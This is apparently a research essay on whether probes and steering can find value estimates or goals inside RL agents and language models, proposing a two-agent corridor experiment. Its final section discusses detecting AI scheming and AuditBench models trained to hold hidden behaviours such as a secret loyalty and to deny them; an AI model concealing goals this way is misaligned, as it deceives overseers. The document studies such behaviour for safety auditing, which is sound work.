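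The probe's direction can be a poor one to push the hidden state along. Suppose one number in the hidden state equals the value plus some noise, and a second number equals the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But when the value rises naturally, only the first number changes, so the hidden state moves along (1, 0). Pushing along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which may affect later layers in ways unrelated to the value. Neuroscientists have the same problem with decoders of brain activity. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts decoder weights into activity patterns before interpreting them, because a decoder can give weight to places with no relevant signal in order to cancel noise.

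In the last experiment, the probe chose the better action at each decision and the learned edit pushed the model towards it.

| Task and model | Episodes | Outcome without steering | Outcome with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 100 | 14% reached the goal | 30% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 58% | 64% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 100 | 59% | 68% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 671 | reward of 0.473 | 0.501 |
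| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 |

Every outcome improved with steering, but some of the improvement may not come from a better use of value. In the grid, when a model tried to walk into a known obstacle or off the board, the researchers replaced the move with the valid one that the probe rated highest. An agent stuck in a loop might also benefit from any push that breaks the loop, and the researchers compared whole steered episodes only with unsteered ones, not with episodes that received random pushes. Looping hardly changed in WebShop, so a reduction in looping can't explain much of the gain there, but the 32-billion-parameter model's share of invalid actions fell from 9.7 to 6.2 per cent, which may have contributed.

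As in the test with the robot policy Pi0.5, the experimenters supplied the preference for high value, so the gains don't show that the models already had it. In the grid, the learned edit may not act through value. It comes from prompts in which a cell becomes blocked, so it could work by making the model behave as if an obstacle were in the way.

### Did the model compute the value?

The value can be "represented but not used" only if the model represented it. The model may instead have represented only a map of the grid, from which the probe computed the values.

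The prompt gave the agent the map by listing the known cells, and another linear probe recovered all 25 cell labels without error in 72 to 80 per cent of cases. Luo and colleagues compared their value probe with Manhattan distance, which counts the horizontal and vertical steps to the goal and ignores obstacles. The probe did much better than Manhattan distance where a known obstacle forced a detour, so it must use more than the direction and distance of the goal.

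The Manhattan-distance baseline doesn't rule out a probe that also reads the obstacles. In one of the paper's examples, the agent is directly below the goal and the next cell up is blocked, but going up would still reduce the Manhattan distance. Suppose a probe adds points for "up" and subtracts points for "down" because the goal is above, then subtracts more points for "up" because that cell is blocked. Left and right will correctly score highest, even if nothing has searched for a route. A fairer baseline would be a linear probe that is given the goal's direction and the list of blocked cells, and is scored on how often it finds the best move.

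Another result makes it less likely that this alternative fully explains the findings. A linear probe on a single hidden state could estimate the distance to the goal from every cell in the grid, including cells where obstacles lengthened the path. The probe's error fell in the middle and later layers. Path length isn't a simple sum over obstacles, because a wall may add no steps or many depending on where the gaps are. If a weighted sum of the hidden state's values predicts path length well, the model has probably already computed part of it. But in a grid this small, most detours are short, so a rough approximation could be quite accurate.

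If a model computes the values but ignores them, its mistakes come from how it selects actions. If it has only the map, it makes mistakes because it never works out the values that the map implies.

### Goals in the weights

In the grid, a probe found more than the agent seemed to use. Bush, who led the Sokoban work on planning, found the opposite in *Searching for Goals*. The agent in that study played Craftax, a two-dimensional game that, like Crafter, is modelled on Minecraft and rewards achievements.

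Bush trained linear probes to predict which achievement the agent would complete next, what it would gather or craft next, and which square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observations. For example, an agent that has no wood and is standing next to a tree will probably collect some, which can be predicted from the observation alone. Steering along the probes' directions didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

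Changing the agent's weights did change what it pursued. Bush trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on new rewards, such as one for killing cows or one for making torches, while discouraging large changes to the weights. He then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. When he copied the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

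The corridor agent shows how a goal could be in the weights without appearing in the hidden state. The five numbers in its hidden state record only which cell it is in. Suppose the next layer's weights turn each of those numbers into the action "right". If an experimenter changes these weights to produce "left", the agent will behave differently, but its hidden state in each cell will be the same. A probe could not tell the two agents apart from their hidden state in any one cell.

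Bush's experiment doesn't prove that the original agent already had those goals. The copied weights came from new training, which may have created a goal or merely strengthened an existing habit. One of the new rewards was for placing stone on water, which the ordinary game doesn't specifically reward. Bush leans towards thinking that the weights hold reflexes tied to particular tasks, such as approaching a cow when one is visible. He found no common set of weights that could direct the agent to whichever goal an experimenter chose.

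## An experiment that could separate a goal from a forecast

It is hard to judge whether a probe has found an agent's goal when nobody knows the goal, so an experimenter could train two agents on different, known goals and check whether a probe can tell them apart. The design proposed below combines controls that researchers have used separately, and no published study appears to have run all of it.

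### Two agents that walk alike

Agent D receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door, and agent E receives the same reward for reaching the exit. Both can see a map of their surroundings, and both start training from the same random weights, which will make their hidden states easier to compare. The doorway in the corridor slopes, so an agent that steps into it slides to the exit whatever it does. D and E therefore make the same moves in the corridor.

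If the agents trained only in the corridor, each could earn its full reward by always walking right, without needing a goal. So they also train on many other maps, where the door and the exit lie in different directions. Some doors and exits on these maps are red. A red one opens only one time in ten, and the episode ends if it stays shut.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses a similar starting point to test explanations of agents' behaviour. It trains a separate agent for each of several goals in one environment, then asks people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. The experimenters chose the goals, so they can check the answers.

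The design also needs a spectator model, which learns to predict D's and E's next moves from recordings but never acts or earns a reward. The fourth network is an untrained copy for comparison.

### Did each agent learn its goal?

Rewarding D for reaching the door doesn't guarantee that D will aim for the door. The CoinRun agent learned to run right instead of going for the coin. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced this problem by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels. D and E may therefore need only a small share of maps that separate the door from the exit, but the experimenter still has to check what each agent has learned.

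Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a check of this kind. They scored their agents by a proxy reward, which was not used in training, on levels where the true goal and the proxy goal require different behaviour. Similarly, D should go to the door and E to the exit on maps that neither was trained on.

An agent that goes to neither may have some other goal, or it may not be pursuing a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues separate these cases by testing whether its path is more probable for a system pursuing some goal or for one following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, one policy navigated to where its goal used to be, and the method gave it a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. Another policy got stuck when it started from a new square, and the method gave it a probability of 0.07.

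The behavioural check has to come before any reading of value, because an agent's behaviour and its value estimates can point to different goals. The CoinRun agent's critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been seeking the states the critic valued most, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it walked straight through all 114 times it got there. Even a perfect reading of the agent's own critic would therefore have identified the wrong goal.

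D could also fail because its network doesn't keep track of where it is. The tasks in Allchin's *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) separate this failure from poor control. Each task is a hidden machine with a few states, and a sequence of symbols moves it from state to state. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and the agent is rewarded if the machine finishes in an accepted state. In the simplest task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Allchin knows each machine's rules, so he can calculate the best possible score and use a linear probe to test whether the agent's hidden state contains the machine's current state.

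In some machines, no symbol leads from two different states to the same one, so reading a symbol never erases the difference between them. The trained agents failed the state probe on 86 of 103 new machines of this kind, although the same architecture could learn the state when Allchin trained it to do so directly. On another task, the probe read the state well but the agent earned only 41 per cent of the best possible score, a different failure that reward alone could not have distinguished from the first.

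Allchin also edited the hidden state to represent a different machine state and checked whether the agent's action changed to match. On one task, this worked in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random edits of the same size. Two of the five runs were no better than random. The same training can produce one agent that uses the information a probe reads and another that seems not to, so the experimenter should train several pairs of D and E. Allchin's method would show whether D knows enough about its surroundings for a fair test of its goal. It doesn't identify goals, since every agent in it earns its reward in the same way.

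### Sixteen probes with interchangeable labels

The experimenter now fits four linear probes to each of the four networks, for a total of 16. Each network gets a door probe and an exit probe trained by TD learning, and another pair trained on Monte Carlo returns. The probes use hidden states only from cells 0 to 2 of the ordinary corridor. For the last TD target, the experimenter supplies the known values of the doorway, which are 0 for the door and 1 for the exit.

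The exit targets in these cells are the door targets multiplied by 0.9, so the "door" and "exit" probes measure the same thing. The probes will probably do well on D, E and the spectator. They may even do well on the untrained network, because the map in its input already shows where the agent is.

The ambiguity is deliberate. A probe fitted on these cells could have picked up a forecast of reaching the door, how far right the agent is, or how close the agent is to its own target. It couldn't have picked up a constant marker for "my target is the door", because a marker that never changes doesn't help to predict anything. The probe could only have detected D's aim through something that varies, such as closeness to the target.

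### Changing the world

The experimenter freezes the probes and makes three changes, none of which the agents have met in training:

- A side exit opens off cell 1. E should leave by it, and D should walk past.
- The experimenter picks D up and puts it down on the far side of the door, in a longer corridor, with the door three steps to its left. D should turn round, while an agent with a habit of walking right would go the wrong way.
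- The door turns red while the side exit stays open. D should still walk past the side exit and try the door, because leaving earns it nothing.

The table gives the frozen door probe's expected output under each explanation of what it has picked up.

| Situation | Closeness to the agent's own target | Forecast of reaching the door | How far right the agent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corridor, D or E in cell 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
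| Side exit open, D in cell 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Side exit open, E in cell 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| D three steps beyond the door | 0.81 | 0.81 | Above 1 |
| Red door and open side exit, D in cell 0 | 0.81 | 0.081 | 0.81 |

The third row shows a 1 because the side exit is two steps from cell 0, just as the ordinary exit is two steps from cell 2, where the door probe learned to output 1. A forecast of the exit would also produce this reading, so the experimenter should repeat the test with every exit coloured red. The forecast would then fall to a tenth of its previous size, while closeness to the exit would stay the same.

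No single change is enough. Closeness and position give the same reading at the red door, and only moving D or opening the side exit for E separates them. Real readings would also be noisier than these, and a frozen probe can give odd readings in situations it wasn't fitted on. The experimenter should therefore let each agent finish many episodes from each changed position and compare the probe's readings with the true predictions calculated from those episodes.

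TD learning trains a probe to forecast, so the results will most likely match the forecast column. In that case, D would keep walking towards the red door while the probe's reading fell, and the probe would have failed to detect D's goal.

### A spectator with other agents' goals inside it

The experiment includes a network that never acts because networks can learn to predict agents' behaviour from recordings alone. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings of agents that visited coloured places in a certain order. The agents moved on a grid in one version and controlled a simulated four-legged robot in another. The recordings contained what the agents saw and did, but no rewards or goals, and the networks learned to predict what came next.

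Linear probes on the grid network could still identify the subgoal the recorded agent was heading for, and their confidence rose as the agent's moves gave more evidence. The goal belonged to the agents whose behaviour the network was predicting, just as it belonged to the Q-learning agent when Llama predicted that agent's moves.

The researchers then froze each network and trained a small linear edit to its hidden state for each subgoal. When they applied the edits in the right order, the networks completed new and longer sequences with a high success rate. Without the edits, following a network's own predicted actions would complete such a sequence only about once in a million attempts. An experimenter can therefore make a network that only predicts actions pursue a goal by editing its hidden state, so a successful edit doesn't show that the network was already pursuing that goal. The edits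 worked best in the middle layers, although probes could read the subgoal all the way to the last layer.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) presents a model that infers the goals of simulated agents. When the part of the model that represents an agent's desire is edited, the model's new prediction is consistent with what the simulated agent does when given the same desire. A causal test can therefore succeed even when the goal the model represents belongs to another agent.

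The spectator in the corridor might therefore reproduce the whole "closeness" column, since predicting D well requires knowing D's goal. The experimenter can tell the two apart by feeding both the observations from one of E's walks to the side exit. The spectator's signal should switch to tracking the exit as E turns towards it. D's signal should keep tracking the door, and D's network should still favour walking on. If someone connected the spectator's predictions to a body, it would start to act like D or E, and whether it then had a goal would be debatable. But its signal would still depend on whose behaviour it had just been shown.

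### Moving the signal from D to E

Finally, the experimenter copies the candidate signal from D's hidden state into E's and checks whether E now seeks the door. The experimenter has to repeat the copying at every time step because E computes a new hidden state each time.

A transplant might transfer a goal, a location, or just the next move. Two maps can distinguish these possibilities. On D's map, the door is in the top right corner and D starts by going up. On E's map, each direction leads somewhere different.

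| E's first move | Where it leads on E's map | What the transplant probably carried |
|---|---|---|
| Up | A dead end | D's next move |
| Right | The top right corner, which is empty | The location of D's door |
| Left | The door | The door as a target |
| Down | The exit | Nothing that changes E's choice |

If E goes left, the experimenter blocks the way and opens a detour. E should take the detour if the door has become its target. The opposite swap is just as important because it tests whether D was using the signal. If it was, replacing D's signal with E's should make D walk competently to the exit, which damage to D's network could not explain. For comparison, the experimenter should also transplant random directions of the same size and signals from other runs of E.

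E can hardly work out where to go from a single number for closeness, so the transplant should cover a small group of directions in the hidden state. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) provides a template. It exchanges an eight-dimensional part of the hidden state between a language model trained by reinforcement learning and the original model. Putting the original model's activity into the trained one lowered accuracy by 11.7 percentage points more than the same exchange with a control set of eight directions.

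That comparison works because the two models share a starting point. Agents that started from different random weights may store the same information in different directions, so an experimenter would have to translate between them. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) estimates such a translation from matching observations. It then joins the part of one agent that processes images to the part of another that chooses actions, without further training. The combined agent performs the second agent's task. If D and E also keep the goal in their later weights, moving D's early hidden states into E would leave E heading for the exit.

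In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment to the transplant. They gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a list of small programming tasks, such as checking for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose output represented the task the model was about to start. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier in the text. When the researchers moved this output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same task in the new language. Using the output from one position just before the code began, this worked 96 per cent of the time, counting partial versions of the task as successes.

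The result can't be a copied move, because the two languages need different code. In a related test, the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the list of tasks, and the model switched to the other task about 94 per cent of the time. When they made the same change to randomly chosen heads, it switched in only one case out of 512.

This is good evidence for a signal that specifies what to do but not how to do it. It is weaker evidence that the model has a goal of its own, since the tasks came from the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model often rereads its task from the prompt, checks it against the code written so far and does what remains. They also report that models of this size do not reliably keep to a task when they meet unexpected obstacles. So the signal adapts to a new setting, but there is little evidence yet that the model would keep pursuing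 the task if it met an obstacle.

### What would refute the goal reading

The goal reading makes two claims: that D is aiming at the door, and that the probe's signal carries this aim.

Behaviour can refute the claim about D. If D leaves by the side exit, walks away from the door after being moved past it, or gives up on a red door, then D is not aiming at the door in those circumstances. Provided that D can find its way around similar maps, no probe reading could outweigh that evidence.

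The claim about the signal fails if the reading drops to a tenth at the red door while D keeps trying to get through. It also fails if the reading follows D's position after the experimenter moves D, or if E's reading stays at 0.81 while E leaves by the side exit. Replacing the signal in D is the most direct test. If D still goes to the door, even though the same method can change D's behaviour when applied to other information, D was probably not relying on the signal. It would also count against the claim if transplants from D worked no better than transplants from the untrained network.

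A failed transplant from D to E is harder to interpret. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) compares agents given a goal description that was learned by predicting value with agents given one that was learned along with the actions. It concludes that judging how good a state is requires different information from choosing actions to reach a goal. A signal that a value probe finds in D might therefore be useless to the part of E that chooses moves.

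*STAGE* (2026) reports a failure that is hard to interpret. For 100 pairs of instructions naming different targets for a robot arm, the experiment moved the hidden states at one layer from one instruction to the other. The arm's action moved towards the new target's action in only 37 per cent of cases. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that the robot policy ignores the information, because the edit was a preliminary check on a single layer.

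Some researchers doubt that goals can be found inside a network. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two artificial classification tasks. A separate classifier, given only the networks' raw weights, could not learn to tell which task each network had been trained on. The paper argues that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals cannot be told apart by examining the networks' internals.

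The experiment is a good reason not to expect every copy of D to store its goal in the same place. But very different weights can produce the same behaviour, so a failure to sort networks by their weights doesn't show that they behave alike. Giving each network a few well-chosen inputs could easily have separated the two tasks. The design for D and E also relies on changes in hidden states and behaviour rather than on weights, and its shared starting point removes some of the variation.

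### From planted goals to language models

A method that worked on D and E might not work on a system whose goals nobody had planted. Garriga-Alonso (2023), in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, describes a similar start. He built known rewards into toy models to test whether interpretability probes could recover them, before trying the probes on more realistic models. How the toy models planned was very easy to find out, and he came to think that they were unrealistic. He moved on to the Sokoban agents rather than language models, whose goals seemed hard to probe for.

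Later, in *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming*, he told Filan that he had hoped to find a mechanism in which a network scores several possible futures and the best score determines the action. A researcher might find such a mechanism without understanding how the network represents the futures. But he had become less sure that harmful plans would need it, since an AI might hide its aims through a short chain of reasoning in the moment. Filan objected that scoring actions doesn't make a goal long-term, because someone who likes waving their left arm could score actions by how much waving they involve.

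*AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it when asked. Tools that look inside the model can help an AI investigator discover the behaviour, but the investigator did best with tools that only use the model's answers. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, so a probe that recovers planted goals may be detecting traces of one training method. D and E have the same weakness, and training some copies by imitation instead of reward would help to reveal it.

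The corridor experiment also compares only two goals, while a language model has no short list of candidates. Experimenters can fit a probe for every goal they can think of and still miss the right one. Sen Sharma and colleagues partly avoid this problem by feeding the output of their attention heads into a second run of the model, which describes the coming task in words. On 39 simple tasks where the model had to infer a rule from examples, these descriptions were right 36 per cent of the time. This method needs no list of goals, but it is not yet accurate enough to determine a model's goal.

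A model may also have a goal in some situations and not in others. Mini and colleagues found that their small maze network went to the cheese in some mazes but not in others. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether it did, even after they controlled for the number of steps, so the network seems to have tended to go to cheese that was close by, whether or not it was quick to reach. Garriga-Alonso thinks trained networks are very likely not single coherent agents, and may combine one goal with another or with a simple tendency to go right. A test of D in one corridor could miss such a mixture, and a language model has to handle far more kinds of situation than D does.

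Finally, language models write about people who have goals. A model telling a story about a burglar has to keep track of the burglar's wish to get through a door. The signal for that wish would stay high when the door turned out to be locked, and changing it would change the story. An experimenter could separate the burglar's goal from the model's by asking the model for an ending in which the burglar fails. If the model writes that ending while a probe can still read the burglar's wish to get in, the probe is reading the burglar's goal rather than the model's.
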